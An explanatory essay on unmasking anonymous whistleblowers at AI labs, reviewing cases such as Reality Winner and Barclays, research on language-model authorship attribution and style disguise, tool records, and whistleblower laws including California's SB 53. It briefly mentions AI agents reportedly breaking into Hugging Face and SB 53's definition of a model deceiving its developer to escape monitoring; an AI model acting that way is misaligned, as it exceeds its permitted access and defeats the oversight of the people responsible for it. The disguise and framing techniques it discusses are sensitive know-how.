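A more systematic attempt also pointed to Pence. Kearney, in *We put data science to the test*, took up to 3,200 tweets from each Cabinet member who used Twitter and measured 107 features of the writing, such as punctuation, sentence length and vocabulary. The tweets most similar to the essay came from Pence's account, and Trump's were also close. Kearney told readers not to believe the result, partly because tweets are very different from essays and politicians' staff may write them.

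The most serious problem was that the list of candidates left out the real author, Miles Taylor, so the method could only produce a wrong name. Taylor worked at the Department of Homeland Security and was never a member of the Cabinet.

An analyst writing for the software company Wolfram (2019) nearly made the same mistake. A computer analysis of tweets briefly seemed to identify the author. The analyst then added more candidates, which produced two possible authors, and tested the method on op-eds by known writers. After these checks, the analyst admitted to having no idea who wrote the essay.

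The case against Coates shows what can happen without such checks. In a companion article to the one described earlier, Sperry (2020) reported that the investigators thought the writing samples alone were enough to identify her. They wouldn't share their analysis in detail, so Sperry made his own comparison. He found that Coates and the anonymous author both used "albeit", "robust", "coherent" and dozens of other words, and both had used "sextant" at least once. He accepted that some of these habits are common among people who work in foreign policy, but argued that so many parallels were unlikely to be coincidence.

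This argument is weak because Sperry didn't count how often other officials used the same words, and because most of those words are noticeable enough for a writer to copy or avoid.

Trump said in February 2020 that he knew who Anonymous was but wouldn't reveal the name (The Washington Times, 2020). Taylor came forward on 28 October, more than two years after the essay appeared and six days before the presidential election. He had waited because he thought an earlier announcement would be out of the news within 48 hours, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Former DHS official says he wrote ‘Anonymous’ Trump critique* (2020). No public evidence suggests that the investigators were about to identify him.

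The consequences came much later, in April 2025, when Trump, in his second term, suspended any active security clearance that Taylor held and ordered a review of his work in government. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) adds that the order also suspended, pending review, clearances held by people at organisations associated with him, including the University of Pennsylvania. The memorandum, the White House's *Addressing Risks Associated with an Egregious Leaker and Disseminator of Falsehoods*, accused Taylor of illegally publishing classified conversations. A whistleblower who plans to give their name once the danger has passed can't be sure when that will be, and associates who wrote nothing may suffer too.

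### Six people had printed it

Investigators took only a few days to find Reality Winner, a contractor at a National Security Agency facility in Georgia. In May 2017 she had printed a top-secret report about Russian hacking during the 2016 election and mailed it to The Intercept, a news website.

*Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant* (Garrick, 2017), written by an FBI agent, explains how the government found Winner. The website contacted the agency on 30 May about its planned story and provided a copy of the document. Agency staff noticed that the pages seemed to be creased, which suggested that somebody had printed the report and carried it out by hand. They checked the records, found that six people had printed it, and searched their desk computers. Only Winner was found to have exchanged emails with the website.

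The FBI questioned her at home on 3 June, four days after the website's enquiry, and she admitted mailing the report. She was sentenced to five years and three months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Government Contractor Sentenced for Removing and Transmitting Classified Materials*. A prosecutor said in a Justice Department statement that this was the longest sentence anyone had received for disclosing national defence information to the media without permission.

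Winner hadn't written the report, so her writing style was irrelevant. Printing records narrowed the suspects to six people, and her emails to a news website then identified her among them. Neither piece of evidence would have been conclusive alone, because five innocent people had also printed the report and an employee can write to a news website for many reasons. The affidavit doesn't specify what her emails were about.

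The website also helped the investigators when it showed the agency a copy of the document to check that it was genuine, as journalists often do. The copy revealed that the source had used a printer, so the agency knew which records to check.

### Marks on the page

The copy that The Intercept put online also contained a pattern of tiny yellow dots, which many colour laser printers add to every page and which are too faint for most readers to notice. After the story came out, the security researcher Robert Graham enlarged and decoded the dots. The Salt Lake Tribune (2017) reported that they gave a printer model number and the serial number 29535218.

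The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had decoded the dots years earlier. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* explains that the dots from at least one line of printers record the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. The US Secret Service said the dots were part of an arrangement with manufacturers to catch counterfeiters.

Nobody has shown that printer tracking dots gave Reality Winner away, though people often tell her story that way. EFF pointed out that the affidavit doesn't mention the dots and that they may have played no part in the investigation. The NSA already had a record of who had printed the document. The dots would matter more to an organisation without such a record, because they can show which printer produced a page and the minute it was printed.

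EFF also warned that a newer kind of marking seems to shift dots in the printed text instead of adding new ones. It is therefore safest to assume that pages from any colour laser printer are traceable, even if no yellow dots are visible.

An employer can apply the same idea to its files. Suppose 12 people at Mara's lab need the plan for the shortened safety test, and the lab gives each of them a copy with one sentence worded slightly differently. If a newspaper quotes that sentence, the lab can tell whose copy it came from. Retyping the page would remove any marks in the layout but not the altered wording. A journalist who describes the plan in their own words reproduces neither the marks nor the wording, although the facts in the story still point to the 12 people who had it.

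### The chief executive's search

On 21 June 2016 a board member at the British bank Barclays received an anonymous letter from someone who signed as "John Q. Public" and claimed to be a long-term shareholder. The letter criticised the bank for hiring a senior executive and raised concerns about how Jes Staley, the chief executive, had dealt with matters involving the same person at a previous employer. Three days later a New York office received a second letter with similar complaints, apparently from a group of employees.

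According to the *Final Notice* (2018) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of Britain's two main banking regulators, Staley asked the bank's security department on 28 June to find out who had written the first letter. Senior colleagues advised him against this the next day, and he stopped. On 8 July the compliance department told him that the complaints about the hiring process appeared to be unsubstantiated. Staley took this to mean that the bank no longer regarded the letter as whistleblowing. Three days later he told the security department that he had clearance, and the search resumed.

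The searchers concentrated on the envelope. By 27 July, contacts in the United States had found out when and where someone bought the postage, and what it cost. The security department then tried and failed to get video of the purchase, and on 3 August it told Staley it couldn't identify the writer.

New York's financial regulator found that a US postal inspector had helped with the search for the informant after hearing that the letter was "a threat to the bank" and involved possible crimes, although the bank had no evidence of either (Hamblin, 2019, *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant*). Neither regulator's account mentions anyone comparing the wording of the letters with employees' writing.

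Staley believed the writer was a former colleague from outside the bank and the complaints were false and malicious. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised him for overlooking a real risk that employees had written both letters. He had deliberately not pursued the second letter because he recognised that the bank's whistleblowing policy might cover it, but the complaints were so similar that finding out who wrote the first letter could also have exposed whoever wrote the second.

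The regulators give different impressions of how much he misunderstood the rules. The British regulator accepted in its notice that he misinterpreted the call on 8 July. According to Hamblin's summary of the New York findings, colleagues had firmly warned him more than once, and he increased his efforts three days after the last warning.

The two British regulators fined Staley £642,430 in total, according to one of them, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). They found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, but did not find that he had acted without integrity. Barclays took back £500,000 of his bonus. New York fined the bank $15 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Barclays Fined by New York After CEO Tried to Find Whistleblower* (2018). The British regulators also required Barclays to report to them each year, until the end of 2020, on any attempt to identify an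 anonymous whistleblower.

### Two dismissals at OpenAI

The best-known dismissals at an AI lab didn't involve anonymous writers. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* that Aschenbrenner later said he lost his job after sharing a safety document with outside researchers. Zvi notes in *OpenAI #8* that this is only Aschenbrenner's side of the story.

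The second case began on 1 October 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people but did not name them. The company said they had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information, and that an internal investigation had found conduct "outside established company procedures". Riley cites a Wall Street Journal report that they allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation.

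By 9 October the three had identified themselves as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how its AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further explanation.

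Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust, but it gave no details of what the researchers had done wrong.

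No public account connects the 2024 or 2026 dismissals with stylometry or with the leak-tracing tool that OpenAI reportedly uses. Korbak, Wang and Balesni did not report anonymously. They disagree with OpenAI about what they were allowed to share and why they lost their jobs, not about authorship.

The case may still affect anonymous reporting. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If they are right, more employees with concerns will stay silent or try to report them anonymously.

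### Searches that leave no public case

Sources have been exposed by access records and by how few people knew what was leaked, most clearly in Winner's case. Writing style has been less reliable. It correctly identified a novelist, who could still deny authorship until someone found his handwriting, but it also pointed to several officials who were not the authors. Narrowing the search to the few people who knew the information can mislead investigators too. Coates was one of the few people at the meetings described in *A Warning*, but she didn't write it.

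But these cases are a poor guide to how often employers search for writers, because the known cases are only the ones that became public. According to KYC360, Barclays' board learned of Staley's search in early 2017 because a second whistleblower reported it. The search had ended about five months earlier. Without that report, there might have been no investigation, fines or public case.

An employer has little reason to announce that it tried and failed to identify a writer by style, and it can easily hide a successful search. Suppose a language model picks out an employee, Mara, as the likely author of a memo. Her employer can then check her access log, find that she opened the test plan, and cite only the log when it dismisses her. She would need internal records to prove that the style search came first, and she probably couldn't get them without a court or a regulator.

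A style search also involves fewer people who might report it. Barclays needed its security department, staff in the United States and a postal inspector to trace one envelope. Today a manager with the text of a letter and a language model could try to identify its writer alone, in minutes.

The absence of public cases is weak evidence that nobody is searching. If each secret search had a 2% chance of becoming public (an invented figure), 50 searches would still have a 36% chance of producing no public cases.

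## Can a writer hide their style?

Mara can't know whether anyone will try to identify her by her writing style, but she can change her memo before she sends it. Style obfuscation means rewriting a text to make its author harder to recognise without changing its meaning. She could do this by hand, ask a language model to do it, or use software to translate the memo into another language and back. How well each method works depends on whether the searcher looks only at her style or also at what she knows.

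### Disguise by hand

*Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012) describes a hypothetical employee in much the same position as Mara. The employee publishes an unsigned letter about abuses at a company of about 100 people, and her boss collects 6,500 words of each employee's writing to identify her.

To test what such an employee could do, the researchers recruited 45 people online, none of them professional writers. Each person supplied at least 6,500 words of existing formal writing and wrote two new passages of about 500 words. In one, they described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style, with no advice on how to do it. In the other, they described their day in the style of Cormac McCarthy's *The Road*, after reading an extract. The whole task took about an hour.

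Three attribution programs then analyzed the passages to identify their writers. The programs' accuracy could exceed 95% on undisguised writing but fell to about chance on the disguised passages, where only the strongest program did any better. Depending on the program, up to 67% of the imitations were attributed to McCarthy. Machine translation into German or Japanese and back lowered accuracy only a little and often changed the meaning.

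The comparison was flawed because the programs' normal accuracy was measured on the participants' old essays, while the disguised passages were about new topics. People's style shifts with the topic, so accuracy might have fallen even if nobody had tried to disguise their style.

*Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022) corrected this by giving everyone the neighbourhood topic and randomly choosing some people to write normally. It confirmed that disguise and imitation both help, but concluded that the original experiment had overstated how much. With ten candidates, the programs still named the right person about 20% of the time, twice the rate expected by chance. This figure is rough because the groups had only 17 to 27 people each. Translating a text into another language and back hid style better than it had in 2012, but not as well as disguising it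 by hand.

Disguising your style by hand needs no software, which matters if your only computer belongs to your employer. But both experiments used programs that mostly measured habits such as the use of function words and punctuation, and neither tested the method against anything like Fable 5.2. Mara can remember to write "because" instead of "since", but her writing will still show what she knows about the safety test.

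### Asking a model to rewrite the text

Desai and colleagues tested whether rewriting a text hides its author from current models. They had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts from their main experiment twice each, telling it to make the author's style less identifiable while keeping the content and meaning. They then asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon who had written the originals. The table shows the share of texts for which each model named the right author, averaged over the two rewrites.

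| Texts | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% | 40.7% | 15.0% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Public peer reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.4% | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Research papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 31.7% | 25.0% |

Rewriting reduced Opus 5.5's correct answers by more than 60% on private reviews but by only about a tenth on papers. A likely reason is that rewording a paper doesn't change its methods, arguments or references. The drop on private reviews is the most encouraging result for Mara, but those reviews came from only six people.

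Rewriting helped well-known writers the least. For 34 of the stories, Opus 5.5 had reported being very familiar with the author. It named 32 of these authors from the original stories and an average of 27.5 from the rewrites.

Desai and colleagues didn't test Fable 5.2 on rewritten texts, and they didn't rewrite the ICML reviews. Fable 5.2 did much better than both models on the original private reviews, so it would probably also do better on the rewrites.

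Wang reached a much more optimistic conclusion a year earlier. In his experiments, small downloadable models (8 to 9 billion parameters) reduced the accuracy of standard attribution programs to nearly chance when simply told to write differently. They did so more reliably than the far larger GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More elaborate instructions, such as a persona to adopt or sample texts to copy, often made the disguise worse.

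The two results are compatible because they involve different attribution tools. Wang's programs had to match a text to known samples from a short list of people, and changing the wording breaks that match. Opus 5.5 can also recognise an author's subject and opinions. Rewriting should therefore protect a writer better against a colleague with a stylometry program than against someone using a current language model.

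### Why AI-drafted reviews were hard to attribute

Some writers may go further and let an AI write the whole text. This may look very safe, because in Desai and colleagues' study, models identified the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of the public reviews that a detector classed as AI-written. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 45% of the reviews classed as human and 24% of those classed as mixed.

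This doesn't show that AI drafting would protect Mara. The models were asked which human wrote the text, and a model that classifies the text as AI-written has no good answer to that. In a related test on public reviews, about half of the replies that named nobody attributed the review wholly or partly to AI. A searcher could ask something else, such as whose ideas the text contains, and nobody has measured how well that would work.

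The AI-drafted and unaided reviews also came from different people. Reviewers who let an AI write for them may be less well known, or may have published less in English, which would make them harder to identify even if they wrote their own reviews. A fair test would compare both kinds of review from the same people.

How well an AI hides a writer probably also depends on how many of the ideas the writer supplies. A reviewer in a hurry may upload a paper and accept whatever the AI writes, so few of the ideas are the reviewer's own. Mara would have to supply the dates, the test and her objection herself. Current models can detect such a contribution. In another of Desai and colleagues' tests, Fable 5.2 recognised 99% of the texts in which a person had come up with the ideas and an AI had produced the wording. Identifying that person is much harder, but the result shows that the ideas remain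 visible after a rewrite. Fable 5.2 still named a co-author of four of the 30 research papers that the detector classed as AI-written.

### Guided rewriting

A plain instruction to rewrite a text doesn't specify which features identify the author. In February 2026, Zhang and Zhang, of the CISPA research centre in Germany, tried to supply these features with an AI agent. The agent first tries to identify the author of a news article and records which features helped most, such as long sentences or a favourite technical term. It turns these into suggestions, which a language model uses to rewrite the article. A writer who doesn't want AI-generated text can follow the suggestions by hand.

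In the first of two tests, the agent had 500 earlier articles by one journalist and had to decide whether a new article was by the same person. It scored 0.83 on the F1 measure, where random guessing scores about 0.5. Plain paraphrasing lowered the score only to 0.76, because it often kept the sentence structure. Guided rewriting lowered it to 0.56. In the second test, the agent had to find the author in a large database. Its top three names included the right journalist for 15.6% of the original articles, 3.5% of the paraphrased ones and 1.2% of those rewritten with guidance.

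These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The same agent gave the advice and then did the searching, so the rewriting removed the features that agent relied on. Mara's employer might rely on different features. The tests also covered only English news and used GPT-4.1, which is now an old model.

Zhang and Zhang checked that the rewritten articles kept their meaning by comparing embeddings, which mainly capture what a text is about. A rewrite that turned "three days" into "five days" could easily pass this check. That error would hardly matter in a test of attribution, but it could destroy the writer's credibility in a complaint.

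### Hiding across many posts

A pseudonymous account is harder to protect than a single memo, because small habits that survive each rewrite add up across posts. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) cites an earlier experiment with unmodified Reddit comments. A program's top eight guesses included the right author 2% of the time when it had one comment and 93% of the time when it had 16.

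Most rewriting tools treat each post separately. If a tool gives every tidewater post the same style, the posts may no longer look like Mara's normal writing, but they still resemble each other. Ma and colleagues' system chooses an account's rewrites together. It first reduces each post to a less specific summary, then has a language model write several new versions from it. It discards the half that are closest in style to the original. From the rest, it picks a combination that makes two batches of posts from the same account look different from each other and similar to other people's posts.

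A test of the new rewriting method used 250 Reddit users and 250 bloggers. The attacker had a batch of rewritten posts and had to find the other batch from the same account. With one Reddit post per batch, the right account was in the attacker's top eight 2.9% of the time, which is about chance. With 16 blog posts per batch, this rose to 61%. Two older rewriting tools hid bloggers less well, with rates of 84% and 94%. Even with the new method, a prolific blogger would still be in the top eight more often than not.

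The method can also change a post's meaning. Rewritten Reddit posts kept the original's general sentiment, such as positive or negative, only about 84% of the time. That may be acceptable for someone who wants to discuss money troubles online without being recognised, but for a critic making specific claims about a lab, a change of sentiment in about one post in six would be a serious problem, as would the loss of detail in the summaries.

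### Disguise against imitation

A model that can hide a style can also copy one. *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy* (Nguyen, Hu and Le, 2025) studied how the two abilities interact, using four models from that period on presidents' speeches, Quora posts and essays by ordinary people. One model disguised a text, a second tried to recover the original style from the result, and a third judged whether the original and the disguised text had the same author.

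Disguise usually worked. The best judge was 89% accurate on undisguised writing, but 51% to 76% accurate when it had only disguised texts for comparison, depending on the model and the kind of text. But when models disguised and imitated a text repeatedly, the imitation gradually brought back part of the original style. So if Mara disguises her memo and then has an assistant that has learned how she writes polish it, she may undo some of the protection.

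Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that disguise works less well if the models have background information about the author, such as their academic field, but their results are mixed. In eight of 12 comparisons, the judge was more accurate without this information, mostly by a few percentage points. It is still reasonable to leave personal details out of a rewriting request, since the model doesn't need them.

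### One sentence, rewritten twice

Suppose that the new model at Mara's lab is called Heron and her memo contains this sentence:

> But as I said on 14 May, cutting Heron's endurance test from ten days to three is frankly daft, since the memory fault only shows up after day seven.

A rewriting tool might turn it into this:

> On 14 May, I objected to cutting Heron's endurance test from ten days to three because the memory fault appears only after the seventh day.

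The opening "But", the phrase "frankly daft" and the word "since" are gone, so a program that compares the memo with Mara's emails has lost most of its evidence. But anyone who attended the meeting on 14 May still knows immediately who wrote it.

With the identifying facts removed as well, the sentence might become:

> The company shortened a safety test before a launch, and the new version is too short to detect at least one known fault.

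The sentence no longer reveals that the writer spoke at a meeting, which model she worked on or which fault she knows about, so an outsider has almost nothing to search for. Her manager may still have a good idea who wrote it. If the lab shortened only one test this year, and only six people had heard about it, one of those six probably wrote the sentence.

The last version is also much less useful to a regulator, who can't tell which test to ask about, how much shorter it became or which records would prove it. Mara could keep more of the useful detail:

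> In May, the company cut Heron's endurance test from ten days to three, although one known fault appears only after the seventh day.

An investigator can check every part of this without knowing that Mara objected on the 14th, the detail that singled her out. Before deleting a fact, Mara can ask whether the recipient needs it to verify the complaint. The hardest facts to decide on are those that help verify the complaint but also identify her, as the seven-day fault would if she were the only person who had ever mentioned it.

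The table uses invented numbers to show how style and facts combine to give the probability that Mara wrote the memo. Suppose a searcher compares her writing with the memo and finds that its style is 20 times as likely if she wrote it as if any particular colleague did. A perfect rewrite is assumed to remove all of this evidence. Before considering style, the searcher treats everyone who could know the facts as equally likely to have written the memo.

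| Who could know the facts | Her own style | Perfectly restyled |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 80% | 17% |
| All 800 employees | 2.4% | 0.1% |

If only six people could know the facts, restyling the memo makes a large difference, but Mara is still one of six suspects. Removing the facts that narrow the suspects to those six protects her more, even if she keeps her own style. The right-hand column assumes perfect rewrites. Desai and colleagues' results show that real ones are imperfect, so the true figures would be higher.

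### The record a tool keeps

A hosted model runs on a company's servers, so Mara has to send it her draft. If she works at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, the most obvious tool is her own employer's chatbot. The company could then have her original text, her request to disguise it and the finished version, all under her account. After a newspaper published the memo, the company could identify her by searching those records for a single sentence from it. The records would be far stronger evidence than a match in style.

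Using a competitor's model keeps a whistleblower's text off her employer's servers, unless she does it on a work laptop that the employer monitors. The other company may still keep a record that a court could later order it to hand over. Its privacy terms also need careful reading, because a company that promises not to train on a draft may still store it. Desai and colleagues used most models under terms that exclude their texts from training, but for DeepSeek's model they chose only hosts that retain no data.

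A local model runs on the writer's own computer, so the draft never has to leave it, though copies may remain on the disk. The small models that Wang tested can run on a good personal computer, and stronger downloadable models have appeared since. The main uncertainty is how well a small model's rewrites would hide the writer from a searcher using Fable 5.2. Wang ran the experiments too early to test this. Mara could ask Fable 5.2 who wrote her rewritten memo, but that would mean sending it to a hosted model.

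A rewritten text may also show which tool produced it. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts that Desai and colleagues generated with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Those models wrote the texts themselves, so the signs may be weaker when a model only rewrites a person's draft. Identifying the tool would help the employer very little if everyone at the lab uses the same assistant, but it could shorten the list of suspects if the memo reads like the work of a competitor's model that only a few employees use.

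A recipient who rewrites a report before passing it on can protect its writer from later readers, but the recipient already has the original.

### Suspicion can fall on a colleague

Brennan and colleagues point out that a writer who successfully imitates someone else's style can frame that person. Their participants imitated a famous novelist with very distinctive prose. The style of a colleague's reports would probably be harder to imitate without software, but a language model can help.

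When Opus 5.5 already knew a Reddit user's writing, its imitations of that user, described earlier, sometimes fooled the same model. They never worked for the 149 users it neither knew nor could identify, so colleagues who have published little are harder to frame this way. Someone with access to such a colleague's messages could give the model samples to copy, but Desai and colleagues didn't test this.

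A writer can also shift suspicion onto someone else by accident. Wang shows that translating a text into German and back made a standard attribution program assign it to the wrong author. If Mara's disguise leaves no trace of her style, and her employer always accepts the closest match among six people, the program will pick one of her five colleagues about five times out of six.

Ma and colleagues warn of a similar danger in their own method, which makes an account's posts resemble those of other users. They recommend extra safeguards when the surrounding group is small or sensitive, and a team of six at an AI lab is both. Mara can reduce the risk by aiming for plain, generic prose and never using a colleague's writing as a model, but some risk will remain because even generic prose will be closer to one colleague's style than to the others'.

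## What does the law protect, and does it forbid unmasking?

Mara's employer may still work out that she wrote the memo, however carefully she rewrites it. What the employer may legally do to her then depends on where she works, what she reported and whom she told. The table compares the main laws on three questions.

| Law | Can she report anonymously? | Does it forbid trying to identify her? | What protects her once identified? |
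|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, inside large AI developers | Not expressly | A ban on retaliation and a favourable burden of proof |
| New York's Labor Law, section 740 | It has no rule on this | No | A ban on retaliation |
| US securities law | Yes, through a lawyer | Not expressly, but nobody may impede a report | A ban on retaliation, if the report concerns securities violations |
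| EU Directive 2019/1937 | Each country decides | It forbids recipients to reveal her identity or clues to it | A ban on retaliation and a presumption in her favour |
| UK employment law | It has no general rule on this | No | A ban on dismissal and other harm |

### Who can report what under SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, added section 1107.1 to the state's Labor Code, which FindLaw publishes in full. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

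The section protects covered employees, defined in the text (also on FindLaw) as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a harmful theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that the definition could cover everyone who works on information security, or only the few people who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide. Mara is probably covered if she designs safety tests, but probably not if she maintains the billing system and heard about the shortened test at lunch.

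Early drafts of the bill protected more people. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes a March 2025 version that covered all of a developer's employees. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Legislators also removed protection for contractors, one of several changes that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) attributes to the bill's opponents. LawAI considers this a serious gap because labs often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour.

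A covered employee can report two kinds of problem. The first is a danger to people's health or safety that is "specific and substantial" and arises from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths seems to fall short. The March draft set the threshold at 100 people.

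Mara may do better with the other kind of reportable problem, a violation of SB 53 itself, because she would find it hard to show that a fault on day seven of a test could kill 50 people. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Mara should read her company's framework before she sends the memo. If the company committed in it to a ten-day endurance test, a three-day test breaks that commitment and therefore the law. An older provision, section 1102.5, protects any employee who reports a violation of the law to the authorities or to someone at the company who can deal with it, so Mara wouldn't need to be a covered employee.

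Section 1107.1 also covers her reports only if she makes them to the Attorney General, a "federal authority", a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, notes that a member of Congress may not count as a federal authority, and that the text doesn't specify whether it means California's Attorney General or the federal one.

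The list doesn't include outside evaluators. This gap matters after OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece co-written by people who help AI whistleblowers, says Mikita Balesni was told the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". OpenAI disputes that the dismissals were about safety. Two days earlier, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but employees can't enforce a moral commitment in court.

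### The anonymous channel

Section 1107.1 requires large frontier developers to provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports by covered employees. The developer must update the reporter every month on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone the report accuses.

LawAI found that an employee can qualify to use this channel without qualifying for legal protection. To use the channel, she must act in good faith, meaning she honestly believes there is a danger or violation. The ban on retaliation covers her only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" it, meaning the facts she knows would also convince a reasonable person. Suppose Mara reports a danger because she took a colleague's joke seriously. She has used the channel properly, but if the company identifies and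 demotes her, she may have no claim under section 1107.1.

If a company lawyer runs the web form, that lawyer may have no authority over Mara and may not be a covered employee, and so may not be on the law's list of recipients. The company could then argue that the ban on retaliation doesn't cover her report. A court would probably reject that argument, because it would let a company escape the ban by choosing who reads a channel that the law requires.

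Section 1107.1 does not expressly forbid the company from finding out who wrote an anonymous report. LawAI warns that companies will probably be able to do so, especially if they let only covered employees use the channel. In a hypothetical case, 120 of the 800 people at Mara's lab are covered employees. The writing test from the earlier example catches the author 90% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of other people. If all 800 can use the channel, a flagged person has about a 10% chance of being the author. If only the 120 covered employees can use it, the company can limit the test to them, and the chance rises to about 43%.

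Mara's lawyer could still argue that the existing wording rules out such a search. A company that runs every report through a model that names its author isn't really providing a process for employees to report "anonymously". The section also bans any policy that prevents covered employees from making protected disclosures, and a known policy of identifying authors would deter most of those disclosures. The argument about anonymity seems stronger, because deterring a report isn't quite the same as preventing it, but it only applies to reports made through the channel, so a company could still search for the source of a newspaper story.

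### What happens to a report to the Attorney General

Under section 1107.1 of SB 53, covered employees can use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. According to the Senate committee's analysis, the office must keep a caller's identity and employer confidential during its initial review. LawAI is therefore slightly too harsh in criticising SB 53 for requiring no anonymity or confidentiality when an employee reports to the authorities.

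The protection is weaker after that review. The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, allows the Attorney General to send covered employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies. The office must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but that list doesn't include the risk that the report will expose its writer.

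The public shouldn't be able to see the report, because such reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The Attorney General must publish anonymised, combined summaries every year from 2027, and Luskin quotes a clause that excludes anything that would compromise the "confidentiality of a covered employee". But Mara's original wording could still reach several government offices, where any staff member could paste it into a language model.

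### What a Californian employee can win

If Mara sues for retaliation under section 1107.1, she must first show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that her report was a contributing factor in what the company did to her. It needn't be the main reason. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for "legitimate, independent reasons" if she had never reported anything.

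Suppose the company dismisses Mara for sending a file to her personal email address. If she shows that her memo contributed to the decision, the company has to show convincingly that it would have dismissed her for the file alone, perhaps by pointing out that it dismissed the last five people who did the same.

A court can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues. Mara needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether refusing the order would discourage other employees from reporting. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. The company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

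The sources disagree about what compensation employees can claim. National Law Review's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advises employers that covered employees may claim legal fees and damages for any harm they suffer. Luskin objects that the section doesn't specify damages or back pay, which will lead to litigation over what an employee can recover. The section mentions only fees and court orders, but it also preserves remedies under other laws. Luskin adds that Californian employees may have an older claim under judge-made law if a dismissal violates public policy.

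The fines for retaliation are small. LawAI explains that they fall under the Labor Code's limit of $10,000, not the penalties of up to $1 million per violation that National Law Review lists among the consequences of breaking SB 53. A company that only just qualifies as a large frontier developer takes in $10,000 in less than 11 minutes, so most of the deterrent has to come from the employee's own lawsuit.

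### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

A draft of New York's RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI safety, banned retaliation against whistleblowers, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation for each employee (Whistleblower Network News, *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*). The final law has no whistleblower rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

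New Yorkers still have section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which applies to all industries and is in some ways better than SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Significantly Expands Whistleblower Protections Under Section 740* (2022) explains that it covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Mara wouldn't have to show a risk of 50 deaths, because employees need only reasonably believe that the conduct breaks the law or poses a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety, according to Nixon Peabody's *New York Expands Protections for Whistleblowers* (2021).

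Under Section 740, an employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer and give it time to correct the problem before she goes to a public body. There are exceptions, such as an imminent and serious danger or a reasonable fear that the employer would destroy evidence. If no exception applies, Mara must first raise the issue with the employer from whom she wants to hide her identity.

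Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. It requires an anonymous internal channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries, all of which California already requires under section 1107.1. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine presents these provisions as going beyond California's rules, but another firm, Wilson Sonsini, more accurately describes them as closely tracking California's. Wilson Sonsini adds that Connecticut's SB 5 follows the same model. It has banned retaliation since 1 October 2026 and requires anonymous channels by 1 January 2027.

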